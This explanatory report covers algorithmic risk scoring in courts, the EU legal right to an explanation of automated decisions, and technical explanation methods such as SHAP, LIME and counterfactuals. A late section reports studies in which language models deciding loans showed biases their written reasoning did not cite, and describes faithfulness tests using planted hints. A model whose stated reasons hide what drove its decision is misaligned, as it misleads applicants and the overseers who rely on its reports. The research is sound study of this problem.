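Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool makes more correct flags there. To keep the share of correct flags at 60%, it must also make more wrong ones, and these fall on a smaller number of people who would not have reoffended. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula:

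FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, FPR the share of non-reoffenders flagged, PPV the share of flags that are correct, and FNR the share of reoffenders missed. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ.

The formula covers yes-or-no flags, but Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for numerical scores. A score is calibrated within groups if, for example, 30% of the people in each group who are given a 30% risk reoffend. A calibrated score can have the same average in both groups for reoffenders, and also for non-reoffenders, only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. This applies to predictions by judges as well as by software.

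The gap in error rates can do harm even though it does not prove that Northpointe built COMPAS badly. Chouldechova shows that if a high score brings a harsher penalty, people who would not have reoffended are punished more, on average, in the group with more false alarms. If a high score brings extra help instead, the same error may benefit them. This makes it more worrying that courts used COMPAS in sentencing when it was meant for planning treatment and supervision. The base rates are also questionable because they count arrests, not crimes, so heavier policing of one group would raise its rate even if both groups behaved alike.

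### The case for simple published models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants courts to stop using secret or incomprehensible models. She reports that a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. With a model like that, Loomis could have calculated his score and seen how a shorter record would have changed it.

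A short model also reduces the chance of clerical error. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors, though some may be used only for its other scales. If staff mistype 1% of entries at random, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake. Two people with identical histories could get different scores because of a typing error.

Rudin also argues that an explanation added to a secret model afterwards may not accurately describe how the model works. ProPublica fitted a statistical model to the COMPAS scores and found that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after controlling for age, past crimes and later reoffending. Rudin replies that this finding describes ProPublica's model, which used race, and not necessarily COMPAS, which may be affected by race only through age and criminal history. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter.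 Rudin thinks the COMPAS formula is nonlinear, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite attempts to reconstruct it that suggest it is simple and linear.

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism Prediction* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence that simple models are accurate enough. The study used records from Broward County and Kentucky to predict six kinds of reoffending over six months and over two years. Complex models did not significantly outperform interpretable ones on any of the twelve tasks. Some of the interpretable models fit on one page, and several beat COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a published scoring system that many American courts use for pretrial decisions.

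Rudin co-wrote the paper, so it is not independent support for her view. The models also became less accurate when the researchers moved them from one state to the other. Even with a published formula, Wisconsin would therefore still need the local validation study it lacked.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe mixed results from other research on complex models. The most favourable comes from a 2018 simulation using New York City bail cases, which found that a complex model could have cut failures to appear and other misconduct by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. But the simulation compared the model with judges, not with a simpler model. Complex methods tend to help most with images, sound and text, while a criminal record is usually a short list of facts.

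COMPAS is secret, but it is not very accurate. When ProPublica compared pairs of defendants in which only one reoffended, COMPAS had given that defendant the higher score about 64% of the time. Northpointe's own study reported 68%, and the company describes anything between 60% and 70% as "low to moderate" accuracy. Rudin concedes that no company has an obvious way to profit from a free three-rule model, which may explain why courts keep buying secret ones.

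Publishing the model would explain a defendant's score, but it would not justify basing a sentence on that score. A 19-year-old could see that their age had raised the score and still reasonably object to a longer sentence for being young.

### What judges do with the scores

A score can affect sentences or releases only if judges respond to it. Stevenson's early large study (2018) examined Kentucky, which had its own tool from 2006 and switched to the PSA in 2013. According to Wang and colleagues, releases rose by similar amounts for black and white defendants within the same county, but white defendants gained more statewide because judges in different counties applied the scores differently. A racial gap therefore widened even though the score was published and its formula did not change.

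The first randomised trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) reports that the one participating judge saw the PSA score only in even-numbered cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the trial covered 1,891 cases and that the judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation 70% of the time when the score was shown. Seeing the score made no significant difference to how often the judge was too harsh or too lenient. The PSA's recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge, mostly because they called for unnecessary cash bail.

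The 70% figure overstates the score's influence because it includes cases in which the judge would have made the same decision anyway. Raji and Liu also doubt that the trial shows what would happen if a judge saw the score every time. A judge who sees it in only half of all cases may ignore it to stay consistent, or may learn its patterns and apply them to the other half. Either would make the measured effect smaller. The trial also involved only one judge, so it provides little evidence of how others would react.

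Evidence on sentencing is scarcer. Virginia introduced a risk tool in 2003 to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges often departed from its advice and that its influence declined over time. Judges were more lenient than the tool advised towards some defendants, depending on factors such as age, employment and marital status, and they tended to give Black defendants longer sentences than it advised. The study gives little sign of automation bias, but it suggests that discretion can bring back the kind of unequal treatment that a score was supposed to reduce.

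In a 2025 study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges who received bail cases at random, a minority made better decisions than the algorithm's recommendations would have produced. These judges were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, although the address predicted little. The sample is small, but the results suggest that oversight works when the judge has relevant extra information and knows which parts of it to use.

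Judges vary greatly even without a risk score. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 22,361 bail cases decided by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For 17 of the magistrates, a small set of rules could account for at least 85% of decisions, excluding cases that no good model could predict. Each magistrate treated similar cases alike 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed on similar cases only about 55% of the time. The researchers also read the files for a sample of the unpredictable cases, and every case involved an error in the data, charges from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate heard but the database lacked.

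## Credit scoring and the right to an explanation in EU law

Eric Loomis never learned how COMPAS calculated his score. When a bank turns down someone in the European Union because of a secret credit score, that person is better placed to find out, mainly because of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of a decision, until the EU's Court of Justice largely settled the matter in two cases about credit scores. The EU AI Act adds a separate right, but that right will probably have no practical effect before December 2027.

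### What the GDPR provides

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such processing includes profiling, the use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone, such as their health, work or finances. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

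Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR set out what an organisation must tell people about its use of their personal data. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects the data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks for access. For automated decisions under Article 22, all three require the organisation to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

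None of these articles mentions an explanation. The word appears in Recital 71, one of the introductory paragraphs that give the reasons for the law. It lists the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" among the safeguards a person should have. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law, but they do not create rights by themselves.

In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR gives people only a limited right to be informed. Legislators had put the right to an explanation in a recital but left it out of the safeguards in Article 22. An organisation that gives notice when it collects data can describe its system only in general terms, because it doesn't yet know how a later decision will turn out. Article 15 uses the same words as Articles 13 and 14, so it arguably requires no more than they do. Andrew Selbst and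 Julia Powles replied that information is "meaningful" only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. A person can also request access after the decision, when the organisation has specific reasons to give.

In practice, the dispute was mostly about whether a lender could give only a global explanation of how its scores work or also had to give the applicant a local explanation of their own score. Górski (2026) reports in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that some national courts accepted a global explanation. A court of appeal in Amsterdam, for example, required only the general weights of the factors, not their role in the individual case, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar position.

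### When a score is a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that tells banks and other businesses how likely consumers are to pay what they owe. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as the group has. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in court documents, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she said were wrong.

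According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA told OQ her score and broadly outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint in 2020, and she challenged the rejection in the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

The Wiesbaden court saw that OQ might be unable to get an explanation from either SCHUFA or the lender. If only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA had no duty under Article 15 to explain the logic of an automated decision. The lender might have that duty but could not fulfil it without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court therefore asked the Court of Justice whether the score could itself be an automated decision. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the case as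 the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

The Court applied three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA's scoring was plainly automated profiling. The effects were significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Producing a score is therefore an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

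The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle that applies even if the person never invokes it. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions. German law regulated the use of credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it authorised anyone to produce them. A national law that authorises their production must include safeguards, such as appropriate statistical methods, measures to correct errors, and a right to human intervention.

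The Court did not specify how much a bank must rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it. Suppose one bank refuses 98% of applicants who score below 60, while staff at another examine these applicants' income and savings and lend to 40% of them. The score clearly counts as a decision when the first bank uses it, but this is much less clear for the second. Applicants rarely know how a bank treats low scores, so they may be unable to tell whether they have a right to an explanation from the scoring company.

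Still, asking what usually follows from a score is more sensible than asking whether an employee could have ignored it. A bank cannot avoid the rule just by having someone approve each refusal, the way staff at Polish employment offices approved the categories their algorithm assigned. The reasoning may also extend beyond credit. If an EU authority suspended benefits as HMRC did, a claimant could argue that the flag in the travel data was itself the decision.

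### A phone contract for €10 a month

The SCHUFA ruling established who may owe an explanation but not what the explanation must contain. An Austrian case raised that question. A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, CK, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, claiming that its trade secrets exempted it, and lost in October 2019.

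CK still did not get her explanation. According to the Court of Justice of the EU in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which is hard to reconcile with a refusal over €10 a month. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the 2019 judgment, decided that the company had done enough, although the company had told CK nothing more since then.

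CK then took the city to Vienna's administrative court, which asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

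In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the Court first considered the meaning of the word "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions of the GDPR use words closer to "useful", the Romanian version uses a word for "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish versions use words that stress importance. The English and German terms can also mean that the information is easy to understand. The Court decided that these meanings complement each other, so the information has to satisfy all of them.

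The Court reasoned that the information is meant to help people express a view on a decision and contest it, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. It therefore held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making works and of its result. Selbst and Powles had made essentially the same argument. Because the Court based the right on Article 15 and used Recital 71 only to support its interpretation, the ruling avoids the objection that a recital cannot create rights.

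The organisation must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the ruling, CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The Court did not accept complexity as an excuse for not explaining. On this point it was stricter than the EU expert group of 2019, which had accepted other measures in place of an explanation for black-box models.

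### Why a formula is not enough

A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy the Court, because most people could not understand it. The Vienna court could instead find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. For example, the company might tell her that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. She could then object that the company had the wrong moving date, or that the length of her stay was a poor reason to refuse her.

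Such a statement could still leave out other data that affected the score. The expert gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of data that might have gone into it. If the company explained only the effect of her address, CK would not learn whether being a woman had also counted against her, so the company would have to add which other data it had used. Counterfactuals can also mislead people about the future. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that she needs another $10,000 in her account. She may save for two years and then find that a complex model refuses her anyway because she is older.

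The Court rejected "the mere communication" of a complex formula, so a short table of points with a pass mark, like the simple models Rudin recommends for courts, might well count as an explanation. Even a complex formula may help an expert acting for CK, especially in checking whether the company's simpler account is true.

The Vienna court saw clear signs that the information CK had received did not match the facts. The Court of Justice held that she could demand the profile the company had actually sent to the phone operator, and that the company had to explain why this profile differed from the result it had shown her. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum, and it did not give her a general right to other people's scores for comparison. If a company gives a false but plausible explanation, a regulator or a court will probably have to discover for her that it is false.

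Górski argues that even an accurate technical explanation is of little use to consumers. In Górski's view, a bank should instead justify its decision with an argument that links the facts of the case to the relevant law and contract terms. Górski compares the bank to a judge who hears an expert witness and cannot simply write that the expert decided the case. The comparison works well for a bank that buys a score, because the bank must still decide whether to lend. But a justification can leave out what lowered the score, which an applicant needs to know to contest a refusal.

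### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet's other defence was that its method was a trade secret. Under Recital 63 of the GDPR, access to data should not harm trade secrets, but this should not lead an organisation to refuse all information. The Court held that a company which thinks the information contains trade secrets, or other people's personal data, must give it to the competent supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see.

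Austrian law excluded access as a rule when it would endanger a trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR because a country may not decide in advance how the right of access weighs against trade secrets. For the same reason, CK cannot be sure of seeing any particular item on the expert's list.

This leaves people considerably better off than Loomis, since an EU court can examine the secret and decide whether the person needs to know it. However, the person first has to get the case before a regulator or court, and a small regulator may lack staff who can assess a complicated model. More than five years after winning in 2019, CK had a favourable interpretation of the law but still needed the Vienna court to apply it.

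### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. If an official or recruiter genuinely weighs a machine's recommendation alongside other evidence, the person affected usually cannot use the GDPR right. Article 86 of the AI Act applies to many of these cases because it covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, even if a human has the final say.

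The system must be listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes uses in employment, education, law enforcement, essential services and the administration of justice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, in a way that "they consider" harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This wording suggests that a person does not have to prove the harm before asking for an explanation.

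The person requests the explanation from the deployer, not from the company that developed the system. The deployer must give clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". If an employer's software ranks 200 job applications and a recruiter reads only the top 30, a rejected applicant in 85th place should learn that the recruiter did not read her application because of its ranking, and perhaps that she ranked low because she had no driving licence. Article 86 does not clearly entitle her to learn how the software calculated the ranking. The GDPR, as the Court interprets it, goes further on this point.

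Several kinds of system fall outside Article 86:

- Safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the electricity supply, are on the Annex III list, but the article excludes them.
- AI in products such as medical devices is high-risk under a different part of the Act, so a patient will often have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of a diagnosis.
- A provider may conclude that its system meets the conditions for an exemption from the high-risk class, although it must document its reasons and the authorities can overrule it.

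EU and national law can make further exceptions to Article 86, which also applies only "to the extent that" no other EU law provides the same right. Górski concludes that Article 86 therefore doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive provides its own right to an explanation. Under the directive, a lender whose credit assessment even partly involves automated processing of personal data must explain the assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision. But "to the extent that" could also mean that Article 86 covers whatever the directive leaves out, so Górski's conclusion may be too broad. A phone contract like CK's may also not be a credit agreement, in which case the directive would not apply.

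The problem from the SCHUFA case could also arise under Article 86, which requires the deployer of the system to have taken the decision. If a scoring company runs the model and a phone operator only buys the score, the operator takes the decision but is arguably not the deployer. A court could solve this by treating the score itself as a decision, as the Court of Justice did under the GDPR. Otherwise, someone in CK's position would do better to rely on the GDPR.

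### What applies now

Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026 with most of the AI Act. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation on the proposal for this regulation, explains that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so Article 86 has no practical effect before then. This reasoning still holds because the adopted regulation postpones the same rules and leaves Article 86 unchanged. Article 86 requires a system to be high-risk as well as listed in Annex III, so the listing alone is not enough.

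The AI Act will cover systems already on the market by December 2027 only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A private lender that keeps an old scoring model could therefore remain outside Article 86 indefinitely. Lenders do update their models, though, and regulators may have to decide whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant design change.

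The GDPR right is already available, but Article 22 may change because the Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the amendments would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, which is how the Court read it in the SCHUFA case. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a compromise text in the Council, where member state governments negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The amendments were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

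For now, a person may have to choose which right to invoke based on how much of the decision a machine made and who holds the information.

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score on which another company draws strongly | A deployer's decision based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, with similar effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
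| Recipient | The person whose data the organisation processes, who can ask the scoring company if its score is the decision | The person affected by the decision, who asks the deployer |
| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and the result, in an intelligible form | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Limits | An authority or court weighs trade secrets and other people's data case by case | Excludes critical infrastructure, allows exceptions in EU and national law, and gives way where another EU law provides the right |
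| Practical effect | Since May 2018 | From 2 December 2027, and later or not at all for some older systems |

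## One refused loan explained in several ways

The Court of Justice gave CK a right to an explanation but did not prescribe its form. A lender can explain the same refusal in several ways, and an invented example helps to compare them. Suppose a lender calculates a score for each applicant and lends to anyone who reaches 45:

Score = 20 + 10 × monthly income in thousands of euros + 2 × years at current address − 15 × missed payments

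An applicant earns €2,500 a month, has lived at her address for three years and has missed one payment. Her score is 20 + 25 + 6 − 15 = 36, so the lender refuses the loan.

### Four explanations of the same score

The lender could publish the formula and the pass mark. Nothing else affects the score, so this explanation is complete. But the applicant has to do the arithmetic herself to find out which fact lowered her score the most.

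The lender could do that work for her by comparing her with the average applicant, who earns €3,000, has spent five years at one address and has missed 0.2 payments. That applicant scores 57, which is 21 points more than she does. Her lower income accounts for 5 of those points, her shorter time at one address for 4 and her missed payment for 12.

These contributions depend on whom the applicant is compared with. Suppose the average refused applicant earns €2,200, has four years at one address and has missed 1.5 payments, which gives a score of 27.5. Compared with this average, she gains 3 points for income, loses 2 for time at her address and gains 7.5 for having missed only one payment. Her missed payment now appears to count in her favour. Both sets of figures are correct, so a lender should say which comparison it used.

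A counterfactual explanation describes changes that would have reversed the decision, and it needs no comparison group. The applicant would have passed with an income of €3,400 or with no missed payment. She can't undo a missed payment, but she can dispute the record if it is wrong. Another four and a half years at her address would also have been enough, but the explanation leaves this out.

A justification has to show that the refusal was right under the applicable rules. As Górski notes, the EU's Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about a consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. Counting a missed payment is easy to defend under this rule. Counting the applicant's three years at one address is harder to defend, because an otherwise identical applicant with eight years would score 46 and get the loan. The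 lender would have to show why the five extra years are relevant to repaying a debt, which none of the other explanations requires.

| Explanation | What the applicant can do | What the overseer can do | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rule | Recalculate her score and find a wrong entry | Confirm that the software applied the rule | Rerun past applications and compare groups |
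| Contributions | See which fact cost her the most | Decide which fact to check first | Look for factors that weigh heavily on one group |
| Counterfactual | Work towards a result, or dispute one fact | See how close she came to passing | Enter the altered application and see whether the result changes |
| Justification | Argue that a reason is irrelevant or unlawful | Consider whether her case deserves an exception | Compare the stated reasons with the law and with what drove the scores |

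### When a complex model replaces the formula

Now suppose the lender switches to a model that has learned its own rules from past loans. For simplicity, assume it differs from the formula only in deducting another 10 points if an applicant earns less than €3,000 and has missed at least one payment. The applicant's score falls to 26. Nobody at the lender wrote this rule or knows about it, so staff have to work out what affected the score from the model's inputs and outputs.

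One way is to calculate Shapley values, which come from game theory. The calculation starts with the average applicant and swaps in the real applicant's facts one at a time, recording how each changes the score. If her income goes in before her missed payment, the income lowers the score by 5 points and the missed payment lowers it by 22, because it also triggers the extra deduction. In the reverse order, the missed payment lowers the score by 12 points and the income by 15. A factor's Shapley value is its average effect over all orders, which gives −10 for income, −17 for the missed payment and −4 for the address. These add up to the whole drop from 57 to 26. With the original formula, the order makes no difference, so the values are the same −5, −4 and −12 as before. SHAP, a widely used program for calculating Shapley values, compares the applicant with many real people instead of one average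 person.

These values are easy to misread. If the applicant earned the average €3,000, she would gain 15 points, not the 10 that her income value of −10 might suggest, because the extra deduction would disappear too. Günther and colleagues show that such a reading can even get the direction of a change wrong. In one example, a plot of SHAP values suggests that a model predicts a higher risk of heart disease for a patient at an older age. When they changed only the patient's age, the predicted risk fell, because the contributions of other factors also changed.

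Another way is to build a local approximation, like the simple rule for a single application that the Harvard group described. LIME, a well-known program, creates many slightly altered copies of the application, runs them through the complex model and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the closest copies the most weight. If the copies all have incomes near €2,500, the formula adds about 10 points per extra €1,000. If some have incomes above €3,000, it adds more, because the extra deduction doesn't apply to those copies. LIME also chooses the copies at random, so two runs with the same settings can produce different explanations.

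The counterfactuals have not changed. With an income of €3,400 she would still score exactly 45, and without the missed payment she would still score 51. Someone who received only the counterfactuals would not notice that the lender had introduced a harsher rule for people on low incomes.

The methods give different explanations partly because they measure different things. SHAP compares the applicant with other people, LIME measures the effect of small changes, and a counterfactual identifies a change large enough to reverse the decision. A lender could exploit this by choosing whichever method makes an awkward factor look least important. An auditor can prevent that by specifying the method, comparison group and settings before seeing any results.

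### Ranking the methods and warning their readers

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to find which of ten explanation methods best fits the law. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether it names only factors that influenced the output, whether similar cases get similar explanations, and how few factors it lists. They then weighted the ratings by how strongly they thought each part of the Act requires each property.

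SHAP scored highest for the right to an explanation in Article 86, with 0.80 out of 1. Anchors, which searches for a short if-then rule, scored 0.68, and RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to build a set of rules, scored 0.67. By the same calculation, DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, also gets 0.67, and LIME gets 0.40.

The ratings are judgements based on the research literature, not measurements. ChatGPT drafted them, and Sovrano and colleagues then changed every one. Small changes to the legal weights did not alter the ranking of the methods, but that test did not cover errors in the ratings. The researchers gave SHAP full marks for naming the right factors, which is hard to reconcile with the heart disease example unless accuracy is judged separately from ease of interpretation. SHAP's values add up correctly, but a doctor can still misinterpret them. The researchers also warn that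 a high score does not prove compliance.

Günther and colleagues would keep the existing methods but require the provider to attach an "explanation card" stating what a reader may conclude. This would help even with the original formula. Suppose the applicant learns that €3,400 would be enough and takes a job at that salary in another city. Moving resets her years at the address to zero, so she scores 39, the lender refuses her again, and she would now need €4,000. A card could have stated that €3,400 or more is enough as long as she does not move or miss another payment.

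To write such a card, the provider calculates how far the applicant's circumstances can change before the advice fails. Günther and colleagues did this for a model trained on German credit data. Their card for a refused applicant recommends opening a savings account and saving 100 Deutschmarks. The advice still holds if she saves more, provided she does not open a checking account. Changes in her job or number of dependants could also affect the result. The researchers also prove that a counterfactual gives no reliable information about a model if it fails after tiny changes to both the applicant's original data and the suggested target. The card would reveal this weakness, which an ordinary counterfactual does not show.

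The cards make interpretation the job of the provider, who has access to the model, instead of the applicant. But Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether people who receive a card make fewer mistakes, and their SHAP card, meant for doctors, is fairly technical. A card also can't make a strange rule reasonable, and the German applicant may well wonder why opening a checking account should lead to a refusal.

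### Explanation and justification

Górski considers this the main failing of technical explanations. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone reached a conclusion) and the context of justification (how they defend it). We do not expect a judge to report which neurons fired during a trial, but explanation software provides something similar for a bank's model. In Górski's earlier research, lawyers were unsure what to make of texts in which such software had highlighted the passages most relevant to a classification.

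This is a good argument against sending customers a list of weights, though a much weaker one against telling them "you would have passed without the missed payment", which requires no technical knowledge. But a justification can leave out the cause. If the lender writes only that €2,500 a month is too little for the loan, the applicant will not learn that the same income would have been enough without the missed payment, which may have been the bank's own booking error.

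A model can also predict legal decisions without relying on the reasons a lawyer would give. Valvoda and Cotterell (2024), in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, studied models that predict whether a court will find that someone broke the law. They estimated how much each of about 8,000 earlier cases had influenced a prediction, then compared the results with the precedents judges used. The strongest correlation was 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match. Models that predicted outcomes better did not necessarily match the judges' use of precedent more closely. So even when a model and a judge reach the same result, the judge's reasons would not explain how the model reached it.

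Researchers have tried to bring a system's output and its reasons closer together. *Justifiable Artificial Intelligence* (Wehnert, 2023) proposes that AI systems for lawyers retrieve evidence both for and against their own claims and leave the choice to the user. This suits legal research, where a lawyer can read the sources and reject the claim. It helps a loan applicant less, because evidence that a refusal was reasonable does not show why the lender refused.

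Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, go further and recommend systems that reason through competing arguments. One rule might support refusal because the applicant missed a payment, another might support approval because the bank caused the missed payment, and a third would determine which prevails. The applicant could then challenge a particular argument, much as she would in court. If the system actually uses these arguments to reach its decision, they both explain and justify it. Arguments added afterwards to explain a complex model's decision may be as misleading as any other explanation added later. Prajescu and Confalonieri acknowledge that the approach still needs testing in real courts.

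### Reasons written by language models

Górski suggests that large language models could write the justifications from the facts of the case and the output of explanation software, supported by a layer of logical rules. A lender could also let a language model decide on the loan and give its reasons. To be faithful, an explanation must name what drove the output. The model's reasons would probably read well, but it generates them as text, just as it generates the decision, and they may leave out something that affected the outcome.

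Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested this with 2,500 synthetic loan applications and seven models released in 2025. They paired applications that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's gender, religion or tone of writing, and compared the approval rates. They then checked whether the models' written reasoning cited that factor when the decision changed. They classed the factor as an unstated bias if the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of these cases.

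Five of the seven models approved women about two to three percentage points more often than men, usually without citing gender. Three models favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt as insurmountable in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

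Some of those decisions probably changed at random, since a model can answer the same question differently twice, and an accurate explanation of those changes would not cite religion. But randomness does not easily explain why the approvals consistently favoured one group. The effects are small, and the altered applications may have differed in ways the researchers did not intend. However, the test is lenient in counting any discussion of a factor as disclosure, even a denial that it matters. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' backgrounds and dismissed them as "irrelevant to financial underwriting". A model could pass the test this way even if those backgrounds influenced its decisions.

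Other researchers introduce the influence themselves. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, describes a common version. Researchers take questions that a model answers correctly and add a hint that suggests a wrong answer. When the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning cites the hint as an influence. The score is the share of switches where it does, so if 40 answers change and the reasoning cites the hint's influence in 10 of them, the score is 25%. The score is easy to interpret because the researchers know what caused the change, but it covers only the influence they introduced.

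A lender can more easily test a counterfactual that a model gives for its own decision. If the model's explanation is that it would have approved the loan at €3,400, staff can enter that figure and check the result. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of test on ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each model classified a text, such as a film review, edited it as little as possible to try to change that classification, and then classified the edited version. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

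When Kalyvas and colleagues told the models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits became smaller and closer to what human readers considered important, but less likely to change the classification. An explanation can therefore sound sensible and still be wrong about what would change a model's decision. These models are several generations old and current ones may do better, but a lender would have to test its own model on loans rather than rely on results for film reviews.

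The lender would also have to repeat the test. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that current tests of faithfulness do not suit language models' explanations of their own answers, since both the answer and the explanation can vary between runs. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision. For a single refusal, staff could run the original and altered applications perhaps twenty times each and compare the approval rates. If the model approves the original in nine of the twenty runs, the applicant has good reason to complain, whatever explanation she receives.

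A lender can avoid much of this trouble by using a published formula to decide on the loan and the language model only to write the letter. Staff can then check every figure in the letter against the formula.

Even so, some applicants might get better letters than others. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five models 80 pairs of scenarios about hiring, medicine, credit and law, and asked them only to explain the decision stated in each. The scenarios in each pair differed only in a name or other sign of the person's gender, race, age or religion. Veldanda found significant differences in the explanations on all eight measures, including length, tone and difficulty of the language.

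The study's main result is weaker than it looks because the study measured the size of each difference regardless of direction, so any two explanations of unequal length count as a disparity. Two white men with different names might also get letters of different lengths, and without that comparison readers cannot tell how much of the difference comes from group membership.

The results that take direction into account are more informative, and only 4 of the 25 are significant. Explanations for women were about 17 words longer than those for men and contained slightly more distinct reasons. Explanations for Muslims contained about 1.5 fewer reasons than those for Christians, and their language was slightly harder, but this comparison used only eight scenarios. Explanations did not differ significantly by race. With 25 tests, chance alone would produce about one significant result on average.

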